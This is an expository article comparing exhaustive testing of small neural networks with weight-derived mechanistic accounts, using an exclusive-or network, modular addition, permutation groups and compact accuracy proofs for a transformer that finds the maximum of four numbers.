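# Exhaustive testing versus mechanistic explanation in small neural networks

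## Small networks, complete tests and accounts read from weights

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, so people who want to rely on it have to find out what it does. Usually they test it by running it on inputs whose correct answers they know and counting the mistakes. They can also study the weights to work out how the network turns inputs into outputs, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability.

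Tests of a large network cover a tiny share of its possible inputs, and descriptions of its weights leave out much of the network. Some very small networks, however, have a finite input domain, which is a set of possible inputs that someone can list in full, such as the 12,769 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112. A computer can run the network on every input in the set. This is exhaustive evaluation, which several papers call brute force. It is an open question what an account of the weights still adds once the network's output for every input has been recorded.

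### A network with four possible inputs

In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) start with the single unit. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a further number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Units that feed other units rather than producing the final output are called hidden units.

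Two hidden units are enough for a complete working example. The inputs x1 and x2 can each be 0 or 1, and the network computes

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
output = h1 - 2*h2
```

An output above 0.5 counts as the answer 1, and anything else counts as 0. The weights into the hidden units are all 1, the biases are 0 and -1, and the output weights are 1 and -2. The textbook's version of this network also applies a ReLU to the output, which changes nothing because none of the four outputs is negative.

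| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output | Network's answer | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns agree in every row, so the network computes exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A complete table, like this one, lists the network's output for every input in the domain.

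Exclusive-or is a traditional example because no single unit that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of its inputs can compute it, as Minsky and Papert proved in 1969. Suppose that a weighted sum a·x1 + b·x2 + c gave the right answers at a threshold of 0.5. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) require b + c and a + c to be above 0.5, so a + b + 2c must be more than 1. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) require c and a + b + c to be at most 0.5, so the same quantity must be at most 1. These requirements contradict each other, which is why the network has hidden units.

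A network with many possible answers gives each one a score, called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest logit. The small network fits this pattern if the answer 0 has a fixed logit of 0.5 and the answer 1 has the network's output as its logit. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the prediction is correct. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) defines it more generally as an average over a probability distribution of inputs, so inputs that occur more often count for more. On the four rows above, the accuracy is 100% whatever the distribution.

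### Testing a sample and testing everything

Suppose the final weight were -1 instead of -2. On the input (1,1) the output would be 2 - 1 = 1, which is wrong, while the other three rows would stay right. This network has an accuracy of 75% if all four inputs are equally likely. Someone who tests it on four random draws has a 32% chance of never drawing (1,1) and so reporting a perfect score. With ten draws the chance is still about 6%.

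A function of B yes-or-no inputs has a truth table of 2^B rows, so the number of tests needed to cover every case doubles with each added input. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) distinguishes a full table, with every row observed, from a partial one that contains only sampled rows. It defines truth-table error as the chance that a predictor gives the wrong answer on a row drawn at random from the whole table. With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 rows. If a network fails on only one of them, 10,000 random tests have slightly less than a 1% chance of finding the failure.

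Ghoukasian and Kratsios train networks on partial tables and prove an upper limit on the truth-table error that holds with high probability under stated conditions. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many observations, and no finite sample brings it to zero. Exhaustive evaluation leaves no such uncertainty because it measures accuracy on the whole domain.

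Exhaustive testing also shows how a network will perform when the mix of inputs differs from the one in the test, which a larger sample from the same source would not show. The faulty network is right 75% of the time on an even mix, but only 10% of the time if nine requests in ten are (1,1). Anyone with the complete table can recompute the accuracy for a new mix without running the network again. When every row is correct, as it is for the original network, no mix of the four inputs can produce an error.

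All of this depends on the deployed network receiving only inputs from the domain. The network also accepts inputs such as (0.5, 0.5), for which it outputs 1, but the complete table has no row for that input and exclusive-or defines no correct answer there. Free text presents a much harder version of this problem because its possible inputs can't practically be listed.

### Deriving an account from the weights

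Both inputs enter both hidden units with a weight of 1. The output therefore depends on x1 and x2 only through their sum, s:

output = ReLU(s) - 2·ReLU(s - 1)

Between s = 0 and s = 1, the second hidden unit, h2, stays at zero and the output rises from 0 to 1. Above s = 1, each unit increase in s adds 1 through h1 and subtracts 2 through h2, so the output falls back to zero at s = 2. The network therefore outputs 1 when the inputs sum to 1, which happens when exactly one of them is 1. This description of how the network computes its outputs is a weight-derived account because it comes from the network's parameters rather than from a list of results.

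The account becomes more useful when someone changes a weight. If w replaces the 2, the output is h1 - w·h2. In the first three rows h2 is zero, so w has no effect. On (1,1) the output is 2 - w, which is correct if it is no more than 0.5, so the whole network is correct exactly when w is at least 1.5. Raising w to 100 does no harm, since the output on (1,1) drops to -98, which still counts as 0. Deleting the second hidden unit is the same as setting w to 0, and the network then computes ordinary "or".

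No one could work out the figure 1.5 from the four rows recorded at w = 2. Those rows contain the outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0, and a very different network has exactly the same ones:

output = ReLU(x1 - x2) + ReLU(x2 - x1)

One network depends on the sum of the inputs, while the other depends on their difference and ignores their sum. Deleting the second hidden unit from each makes the sum network fail on (1,1) and the difference network fail on (0,1). The intact networks have identical input-output tables, so the tables cannot distinguish them.

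Ordinary training produces both kinds. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained networks with two hidden ReLU units on exclusive-or from 1,000 random starting points, coding the inputs as -1 and +1. The 296 networks that reached a nearly perfect fit fell into six types. Three types depend only on the sum of the inputs and three only on the difference. Theiss and colleagues wrote down a simplified representative of each type, and all six give identical scores on the four inputs but differ elsewhere. At the point halfway between the four inputs, the representatives of the two most common types, one based on the sum and one on the difference, score about +0.71 and -0.71, which are opposite answers. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that these six types are the only ones possible, but two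 would be enough to show that a complete table of outputs does not determine the mechanism.

The account in terms of the sum holds only while the two inputs carry equal weight. If the weight from x2 to h1 drops to 0.4, the network fails on (0,1), where it outputs 0.4, while (1,0) still gives 1. The sum no longer determines the output, so finding the effect of the change requires the full formula. That formula covers every change to the weights, but it is the network itself written out.

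### Three things an account might add

One possible benefit of an account read from the weights is compression, a shorter way to reach the guarantee that the complete table already gives. The example gains little from this, because the account only reduces four input combinations to three possible sums, and someone must first check that the input weights are equal. The saving is larger when the same structure has more inputs. If 20 binary inputs all entered every hidden unit with a weight of 1, there would be 21 sums to check instead of 1,048,576 rows. Gross and colleagues pursued this idea with proofs about a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that finds the largest of four numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes an explanation of a network a good one, treats such proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity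 together.

An account might also explain why the network works. The table records that (0,1) and (1,0) receive the same answer. The weights show why this happens. Both inputs have the sum 1 and produce the same pair of hidden values, (1,0), so the output unit cannot distinguish them. Some researchers hold that enumeration can never provide this kind of explanation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers modulo 59, a task with only 3,481 possible pairs. They write that exhaustive enumeration "does not constitute an insight-rich explanation", and they class a description that consists of evaluating every input as a null interpretation. They aimed to use the weights to bound what the central part of the network does, without running all the pairs.

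How a network computes its outputs is harder to establish than the outputs themselves, however. In the example, h2 is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and", while h1 equals "or" plus "and". The output is then "or" minus "and", which is exclusive-or. This description is as true as the one about the sum, and the two are compatible. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a search through a trained exclusive-or network small enough to list every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might carry out the computation. In that search, 159 candidates plus a further 45,543 met common criteria for a good explanation, most of them incompatible with one another, and the paper reports no agreed way to choose among them. Passing the usual checks is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right, even for a network with a four-row table.

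The remaining task is to predict how the network behaves under weight perturbation, which means any change to its parameters, such as added noise, the deletion of a component or further training. The bound on w covers a small case, in which only that weight changes. If the weight on h1, called v, also varies, the two middle rows have the output v and the last row has 2v - w, so the network is correct exactly when v is above 0.5 and w is at least 2v - 0.5. Doubling both weights therefore keeps the network correct, but raising v alone from 1 to 1.3 breaks it, because the output on (1,1) becomes 0.6. The two inequalities determine whether the network is correct for any values of v and w, whereas the original network's table covers only one pair of values.

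Checking all four rows takes less time than reading the derivation, leaves less room for error and settles completely whether the network computes exclusive-or. A sceptic can therefore reply that the four rows never needed an account, and as far as compression goes, the sceptic is right about this example. But checking the rows does not explain why the two middle ones agree. For prediction, the better method depends on how many alterations there are to consider. Testing a single altered network takes four more runs, which is less work than any algebra. The inequalities become useful when there are many alterations, or when someone has to know how far a weight can safely move before moving it.

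## Running every input and what the complete table shows

Anyone can check the four rows of the exclusive-or network by hand. Thousands or millions of possible inputs require a computer, but the run is still routine. The usefulness of the complete table depends on decisions made before the run, mainly which inputs to list and how much of each output to keep.

### Fixing the domain and counting the inputs

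Much of the research on fully testable networks uses modular addition: adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 113, adding 100 and 50 gives 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113. This modulus gives the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs mentioned earlier. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest, so training and testing together covered every possible input. Accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

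The list counts (100, 50) and (50, 100) separately. Both have the same sum, but a network might give them different answers. In other tasks, the order also changes the correct answer. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on the permutation group S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The input is a pair of rearrangements, and the answer is the single rearrangement equivalent to applying one after the other. That makes 120 × 120 = 14,400 ordered pairs.

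The networks that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers have a much bigger domain. Each number runs from 0 to 63, so there are 64^4 possible sequences, and adding a fifth number multiplies the total by 64. The domain is larger still for a network from Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a series of monthly challenges to work out how a small network operates. This network counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten, drawn from an alphabet of ten.

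| Task | Possible inputs | Possible answers | Logits in a full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 12,769 | 113 | 1,442,897 |
| Combining two rearrangements in S5 | 14,400 | 120 | 1,728,000 |
| Largest of four numbers | 16,777,216 | 64 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Largest of five numbers | 1,073,741,824 | 64 | 68,719,476,736 |
| Distinct symbols among ten | 10,000,000,000 | 10 | 100,000,000,000 |

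Gross and colleagues chose inputs of four numbers because that was the longest length for which they could feasibly run every case. They put the number of arithmetic operations per network at about 2^47 for four numbers and 2^54 for five. At a trillion operations a second, each network would take a little over two minutes for four numbers and five hours for five, and they had 151 networks to test. They estimated the accuracy for five numbers from a sample instead.

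The largest of four numbers does not depend on their order, but the network's output might. Testing only one ordering of each combination is therefore safe only if something about the weights rules this out. Doing so would shorten the list to 766,480 inputs, about 22 times fewer than the number of sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63.

A list of test inputs can also cover the whole task but omit inputs that the network may receive in use. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied reads two numbers and an equals sign. Its 113 numbers and one sign can form 114^3 = 1,481,544 three-symbol inputs, of which only 12,769, less than 1%, are properly formed sums. If the surrounding software can pass the network three numbers in a row, a perfect score on those sums doesn't show what the network will output. The tester can either add the malformed inputs to the list, which is still practical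 at this size, or show that the software rejects them. Adding them only records what the network does, since they have no correct answers to score it against.

### Answers, margins and logits

The smallest useful table stores one predicted answer per input. That is enough to compute accuracy, but it leaves out how close the network came to a different answer.

The margin on an input is the logit of the correct answer minus the largest of the other logits, so a prediction is correct when its margin is positive. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, use this definition to separate correctness from confidence, which they measure by cross-entropy loss. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, averaged over the inputs. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 113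 answers has a loss of log 113, about 4.73. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out that a network can be right on every input at any loss below that level, because tiny positive margins are enough. The network of Nanda and colleagues had a test loss of 0.00000024, but a network with a loss of 4.7 could have exactly the same table of answers.

Storing the margins as well as the answers is useful when a change to the network alters the logits. If no logit moves by more than d, no margin moves by more than 2d, so every correct answer with a margin above 2d stays correct. Someone who stored the margins can count those rows without running every input again.

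A tester also needs a rule for when answers tie for the highest logit. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan break ties by a fixed rule and score the resulting prediction, while the accuracy formula of Gross and colleagues counts an answer as correct only if its logit is strictly higher than all the others. A broken network that gives every answer the same logit would get none of the 12,769 sums right under the strict rule, but if ties went to the lowest number, it would always answer 0 and get 113 right.

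Ties become common when a computer stores logits with few digits. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format widely used for neural networks, values near 100 are 0.5 apart, so logits of 100.1 and 100.2 both become 100. With 32 bits, the spacing near 100 is less than a hundred-thousandth. Probabilities are a poor substitute for logits here because 32-bit values just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, and the average loss that Nanda and colleagues report is only about four such steps away from certainty. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) traces some training failures to such rounding errors in the softmax, which reduce the training signal from a large share of the examples to zero.

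Numerical precision can also affect which network training produces. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) reports runs on arithmetic modulo 59 with the overall size of the weights fixed at chosen values. At one large size, the 32-bit and 64-bit runs began to generalise after similar numbers of steps. At a larger size, the 32-bit run began to generalise after about 25,000 steps, but the 64-bit run had not by 60,000. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) compares 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit logits on addition modulo 31 and proposes a corrected loss that removes the failure at all three precisions.

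It is sensible to run a finished network on every input in the number format that the deployed program will use. This shows how the program behaves on that hardware, but not quite how the idealised network with exact real numbers would behave. Gross and colleagues note that connecting the two takes a separate proof that rounding errors stay small, which they leave to future work. A second run at higher precision gives a practical check. If the smallest margin is more than twice the largest change in any logit, the two runs agree on every answer.

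The method also assumes that each output depends only on the current input. That holds for the transformers described here as long as their weights stay fixed, but the software around a network may break this assumption. A program might keep earlier inputs in memory, leave a source of randomness from training switched on, or process inputs in batches whose members affect one another. The table would then describe one particular run. A single stored bit doubles the number of cases, because every input needs one run with the bit at 0 and another with it at 1. A program that remembers the previous pair of numbers has 12,769^2 cases, about 163 million. An easy way to check for such effects is to run the list twice in different orders and compare the outputs, though this can miss some problems, since stored information might matter only after a rare sequence of inputs.

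### Finding the frequencies in the logits

A full table of logits can contain a good deal of structure, and researchers can find some of it without looking at a single weight. Modular addition is the best-known case. Nanda and colleagues found that the logit for a possible answer c, when the inputs are a and b, is close to a sum of waves:

```
logit(a, b, c) ≈ sum over a few k of  A_k * cos(w_k * (a + b - c))

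where w_k = 2*pi*k / 113
```

The whole number k, between 1 and 56, is the frequency of the wave, and A_k is its strength. If c is the correct answer, a + b - c is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, its maximum. Every wave with a positive strength therefore peaks at the correct answer.

One wave would be enough in principle, but its margin would be tiny. For k = 1 and a strength of 1, an answer that is off by one has a cosine of about 0.9985, so the margin is 0.0015. Different wrong answers come closest at different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have a strength of 1, the correct answer scores 5 and the closest competitors, which are off by 16, score about 2.59. The margin is then 2.41, roughly 1,500 times larger.

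McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove a general version of this. If frequencies are picked at random, the number of frequencies only has to grow with the logarithm of the modulus to keep the correct answer well ahead of all the others. They add that networks can learn solutions with one frequency but rarely do.

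A Fourier transform, which rewrites a set of numbers as a sum of waves, recovers the frequencies from the recorded logits. For waves in a + b - c, the calculation is short:

```
A_k = (2 / 113^3) * sum over all a, b, c of
      logit(a, b, c) * cos(w_k * (a + b - c))
```

Over the complete table, the contributions of all other frequencies cancel exactly, so each result measures one wave. If rows were missing, the contributions would cancel only approximately.

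Nanda and colleagues used a more general transform that breaks the logits into waves in a and b separately, so it does not assume that the logits depend on the sum. Of the resulting 12,769 components, only 20 were of significant size, and all 20 came from the five frequencies. This number fits the formula, because cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) each expand into two products of a wave in a and a wave in b, giving four components per frequency.

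They then fitted the five strengths to the data. The resulting formula accounts for 95% of the variance in more than 1.4 million logits, and replacing the logits with its values reduced the test loss from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the transformed logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. These tests alter only the recorded outputs, so anyone with the table could repeat them.

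The stored answers alone would not have been enough. Suppose that a network makes no mistakes and the table contains a 1 for the predicted answer and a 0 for every other. That table has an exact formula too:

```
1/113 + (2/113) * sum over k = 1 to 56 of cos(w_k * (a + b - c))
```

The formula describes addition itself, so all 56 frequencies appear in it at equal strength, regardless of which ones the network used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that the whole addition table can be written with shared waves instead of separate entries, but that a network need not literally carry out that formula.

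Chughtai and colleagues analysed S5 in a similar way and stress that this part of their work was a black-box check. Instead of cosines they used characters, numbers that group theory assigns to each rearrangement. One character is +1 or -1 depending on whether the rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Another is the number of objects left in place, minus one. They scored a candidate answer by combining the two input rearrangements, undoing the candidate, and taking the characters of the result. If the candidate is right, every object is back where it started and the two characters reach their maximum values, 1 and 4. Together, the two characters explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits on all input pairs, and using them alone reduced the test loss by 70%.

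Training does not always produce such a short formula. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden units on all 529 pairs for the modulus 23, and its units covered all 11 possible frequencies. McCracken and colleagues find that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable encoding of the inputs tend to use every frequency, while deeper networks, or those that learn an encoding, use far fewer. The five frequencies are therefore a finding about one trained network, not a property of the task.

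### Many networks behind one table

Logits can sometimes distinguish networks whose answers look alike. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of transformer trained on addition modulo 59. In the first, the logit of the correct answer depends strongly on the difference between the two inputs, and in the second it hardly does. They measured this with distance irrelevance, which is the typical spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same difference, divided by the spread over all pairs. It is near 0 when the difference explains almost all the variation in the correct logits. The first network scored 0.17 and the second 0.85.

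Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks use different algorithms, which they named Pizza and Clock. McCracken and colleagues later described both as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. The recorded logits cannot settle that disagreement, which is about how to classify the computation that produced them.

An explanation can fit the logits very well and still be wrong about the mechanism. Chughtai and colleagues took the character patterns and evidence from the weights as support for an algorithm that multiplies matrices. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later analyzed networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and instead found circuits built on cosets, which are sets of related permutations.

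Some differences between networks never show up in a table of outputs. Reordering the hidden units, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) points out that H hidden units have H! possible orders, a number with 1,167 digits for 512 units, and treats this as a basic limit on reverse-engineering a trained network. With ReLU units, one can also double the weights and bias going into a unit and halve the weights coming out without changing the outputs. The limit seems less serious than the number suggests, because all these networks perform the same computation with their hidden units relabeled or rescaled. The exclusive-or example shows a harder problem, in which different computations produce the same outputs.

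### How briefly the behaviour can be described

Someone might still value an account of the weights just for being shorter than a table with millions of rows. The maximum-of-four networks can be used to test that idea. The comparison below is a rough calculation from figures that Gross and colleagues published, not a result they report.

Each answer is one of 64 numbers and takes 6 bits to store. The table has 16,777,216 rows, so it takes about 100.7 million bits.

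A much shorter description consists of the rule "output the maximum" and a list of the inputs on which the network breaks it, with its wrong answers. The 151 networks had an average accuracy of 99.92%, which means an average of about 13,400 errors per network over the whole domain. A plain list would need 24 bits to identify each input and 6 bits for the wrong answer, or roughly 403,000 bits in total. Because the order of the list doesn't matter, the inputs can be encoded more efficiently by numbering all the possible sets of 13,400 inputs and giving the number of the correct set, which takes about 157,000 bits. The wrong answers add about 80,000 bits, since each is one of 63 possibilities. The total is below 240,000 bits and would be lower if the mistakes followed a pattern.

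The weights are another complete description, because anyone who has them can regenerate the table. The network has 128 weights for the numbers' positions, 2,048 for encoding the numbers themselves, 4,096 in its attention head (the part that selects which numbers to use) and 2,048 for producing the logits. That makes 8,320 weights, or about 266,000 bits at 32 bits each.

| Description of an average network | Approximate size in bits |
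|---|---|
| Table of answers | 100,700,000 |
| "Output the maximum" with a coded list of exceptions | 240,000 |
| All weights at 32 bits | 266,000 |

These figures leave out the short program that applies the rule or runs the network. The gap between the last two rows is too small to mean much. The rule with exceptions is shorter than the weights only for networks that are right on more than about 99.91% of inputs. A network with 99.77% accuracy, one standard deviation below the average, would need about 620,000 bits for the rule and its exceptions, far more than its weights take up. Storing each weight in 16 bits would halve the size of the weights, if the rounding changed no answers.

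For modular addition, by contrast, the weights take up about 80 times as many bits as the complete table of answers. The network of Nanda and colleagues has about 226,000 weights, which take up roughly 7.2 million bits, while the table needs only about 89,000 bits at 7 bits per answer. If the network makes no mistakes, the rule "add and take the remainder" replaces the table entirely.

In both cases, a short description of the task, with a list of exceptions where needed, summarizes the network's answers without anyone examining the weights. Being shorter than the table is therefore not enough to justify an explanation of the weights. Such an explanation could still describe how the network compares the numbers, which the rule "output the maximum" leaves out. It could also save real work if it guaranteed an accuracy without running every input. The list of 13,400 exceptions is small, but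 compiling it and knowing that it is complete requires running all 16,777,216 inputs.

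## Proving accuracy from the weights of a network that finds the maximum

Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether they could prove something about a network's accuracy with less computation than running every input takes. They chose the task of finding the largest of several numbers because it was the simplest setting for that question. They also ran the network on every sequence of four numbers, so they could compare each proved figure with the true accuracy.

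An accuracy bound is a proved minimum for the share of inputs that a network gets right. A bound at or near zero is vacuous because it rules out almost no possible accuracy. A compact proof establishes an accuracy bound with less computation than testing every input.

### How attention works

The networks are transformers with one layer, one attention head, and none of the ReLU layers that larger transformers contain. Each input is a sequence of four tokens, each a whole number from 0 to 63. The network has a vector of 32 values for each token and another for each position. At each place in the sequence, it adds the token's vector to the position's vector, so the result depends on both the token and its position.

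The attention head then controls how much each position contributes to the answer:

1. One matrix (a grid of weights that turns one vector into another) turns the vector at the last position into a query. A second matrix turns each of the four vectors into a key.
2. The head multiplies the query and a key entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of 32. The result is that position's score.
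3. Softmax turns the four scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Each share is proportional to e raised to the score.
4. Two further matrices transform each of the four vectors, and the head averages the results according to the shares.
5. The network adds the original vector of the last position to this average, and a final matrix turns the sum into the 64 logits.

Softmax is the only step that is not linear, so one can multiply the matrices on either side of it together in advance. This produces three tables, each with 64 rows and 64 columns:

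- S, the query-key path, contains the score that each token receives for each possible last token.
- V, the output-value path, contains what each token would add to each logit if it received all the attention.
- D, the direct path, contains what the last token adds to each logit without going through the attention head.

If q is the last token and t_i is the token at position i, the logit of a possible answer c is

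```
share(i) = e^S[q, t_i] / (sum over all four positions j of e^S[q, t_j])

logit(c) = D[q, c] + sum over all four positions i of share(i) * V[t_i, c]
```

Two much smaller tables, left out of these formulas, contain the effects of position.

### The mechanism in the weights

Gross and colleagues trained each of their 151 networks from a different random starting point on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the domain. They studied the tables of one network closely, then checked the same features in all 151.

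In S, the score barely depends on the last token and rises by about 1.236 with each step up in token value, so a token receives about e^1.236 ≈ 3.44 times as much attention as the token one below it. In V, the highest entry in most rows belongs to the row's own token, and the other entries are on average about 21.7 lower. The head therefore copies the token that receives the most attention, which is the largest one. The entries of D are small, around 2.5, and contribute little. Position also hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues set its effect on the scores to zero, the average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

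For the sequence (10, 20, 49, 50), these averages give token 50 about 77% of the attention, token 49 about 23%, and the other two almost none. The logit of 50 is about 12 above the logit of 49. The sequence (49, 49, 49, 50) is much harder because the three copies of 49 together receive 47% of the attention. This reduces the lead of 50 to about 1.5, which the direct path or an uneven row of V could reverse.

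Copying also fails for the lowest tokens, up to about 6, because their own entry is not the highest in the row. This matters only when all four tokens are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

All of this makes it plausible that the networks are nearly always right. But a proof has to rule out any large group of sequences on which a network fails, and averages can't do that.

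### A bound that holds for any weights

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program, C, reads a network's weights and returns a number. The argument shows that this number never exceeds the network's accuracy:

```
for every network M of this architecture:  C(weights of M) <= accuracy of M
```

The argument covers all possible weights, including those of an untrained network, so the bound holds even if the account of the mechanism is mistaken. A mistaken account makes the bound lower, because the shortcuts in C then fit the network badly. The argument is also short compared with the computation, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

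Two such programs require no understanding of the network. One always returns 0, which is a valid but uninformative bound. The other runs the network on every input and returns its exact accuracy. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a 2025 podcast interview with Filan, Gross described an option between these two. Running the network on half of the inputs and counting the rest as wrong gives a bound of about 50% if the network is accurate. An explanation of the weights has to give a better bound than this with the same amount of computation.

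### The cubic proof

A fact about weighted averages removes most of the work. Take the sequences that end in 30 and whose first three positions hold 50 and two smaller tokens, x and y. For some wrong answer c, let v_t be the amount by which token t would favour c over 50 if it received all the attention, with the direct path included. Let w_t be e raised to the score of t. The logit of 50 is higher than that of c when the weighted average of these amounts is negative. The weights are always positive, so only the sign of the sum matters:

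```
w_x*v_x + w_y*v_y + R < 0
```

Here R stands for the terms of tokens 50 and 30, which stay the same. Now suppose that the condition holds for two copies of x and also for two copies of y:

```
2*w_x*v_x + R < 0
2*w_y*v_y + R < 0
```

Adding these two lines and halving the result gives the condition for x and y together. The network is therefore correct on the mixed sequence whenever it is correct on both of the simpler ones, so there is no need to run the mixed one. Gross and colleagues prove a more general version that also accounts for the effects of position, and they describe it as a kind of convexity.

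The simpler sequences, called pure, contain at most three different tokens: the largest, the last and one other. For each choice of largest token, last token and number of smaller tokens in the remaining positions, the program tests every candidate for the other token. In the example, there are 50 candidates, from 0 to 49. Suppose 48 of them pass. The largest token, 50, can be in any of the first three positions, and the other two can each hold any of the 48 passing tokens, so the program counts 3 × 48² = 6,912 sequences as correct. It counts the other 588 as wrong, although the network may get many of them right.

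There are 178,816 of these tests over the whole domain, compared with 16,777,216 sequences. The order of the tokens adds little work because the program only has to try two arrangements, the one that gives the smaller tokens the most favoured positions and the one that gives them the least favoured, and keep the worse result. Each test also takes much less computation than running the network, since the program computes the tables once and then looks up their entries.

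The whole proof takes about 2^25 operations, roughly 4 million times fewer than exhaustive evaluation. Its lower bound on accuracy averages 0.953, compared with a true accuracy of 0.9992. The proof uses surprisingly little of the mechanistic explanation and does not depend on scores rising with the size of the token. Gross told Filan that the only insight required at this stage is that the network finds the answer by attending to a single token, with everything else treated as error.

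The method is called "cubic" because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of tokens. It grows only with the square of the sequence length, whereas the computation for exhaustive evaluation grows exponentially. Gross and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on longer sequences and obtained average lower bounds on accuracy of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, all in under two minutes. The bound for twenty numbers is noticeably below the 99.5% accuracy estimated by sampling, but finding the exact accuracy by exhaustive evaluation would take about 2^148 operations, which is infeasible.

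### Assuming the worst about smaller tokens

To reduce the computation further, Gross and colleagues had to stop testing every combination of three tokens. Instead, they treated many tokens as one group and assumed the worst case for that group.

This is an example of pessimal ablation. Researchers often test an account of a network by ablation, which means removing or overwriting the parts that should not matter if the account is right and checking whether the network still works. An ordinary ablation might set those parts to zero, while a pessimal ablation sets them to the values that hurt performance most. If the answer is still right, it is right whatever values those parts really have, so the test amounts to a proof.

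The steep rise in attention now becomes useful, because it limits the influence of tokens well below the maximum. In the closely studied network, a smaller token with full attention could typically favour some wrong answer by about 43. The largest token usually favours itself by at least 7. Since attention falls by a factor of 3.44 with each step down, the possible influence of one smaller token shrinks quickly:

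| Steps below the largest token | Worst influence, to compare with 7 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 |

These rough figures leave out the direct path and the possibility of several smaller tokens. They suggest that a token one step below the maximum could cause an error, while the identity of a token several steps below makes no difference.

The program uses a minimum gap, typically between 1 and 5. It treats all tokens at least that far below the maximum as interchangeable and combines the worst entries of V with the worst scores, even if these belong to different tokens. It counts any sequence that contains a token inside the gap as wrong, and in the closely studied network this rule alone rules out about 6.9% of all sequences.

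Combining worst cases that can't occur together makes the bound lower than it needs to be. Suppose that a program has to find the minimum of f + g, where both terms depend on a token y:

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 10, give or take 1 | -10, give or take 1 |
| y = 2 | 0, give or take 1 | 0, give or take 1 |

The true minimum of the sum of f and g is -2. Minimising each term separately gives -1 for f, at y = 2, and -11 for g, at y = 1, for a total of -12. Gross and colleagues avoid this loose bound with what they call the mean+diff trick. They subtract from f its average for each y, which is 10 or 0, and add that average to g, where the large values cancel. The new f and g are each at least -1, which gives a lower bound of -2, equal to the true minimum. The method works well when a term varies a lot with one token and only slightly with another, which the account says is true of several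 parts of this network.

The trick raises the average bound from 0.349 to 0.702. The proof that uses it takes about 2^21 operations, a sixteenth as many as the cubic proof.

Some of the proofs also replace whole tables with approximations. S is close to rank one, meaning that each entry is nearly the product of a row value and a column value. The row values are almost equal because the last token hardly affects the scores, and the column values rise with the size of the token. A singular value decomposition splits a table into a sum of such products, ordered by strength. In S, the strongest product is on average about 620 times as strong as the next. If the program can bound the error from using only the strongest products, it does not need to multiply out the matrices behind S.

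Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: exhaustive evaluation, the cubic proof and 100 that need less computation. The main results for inputs of four numbers are as follows.

| Strategy | Operations | Average bound | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive evaluation | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Subcubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
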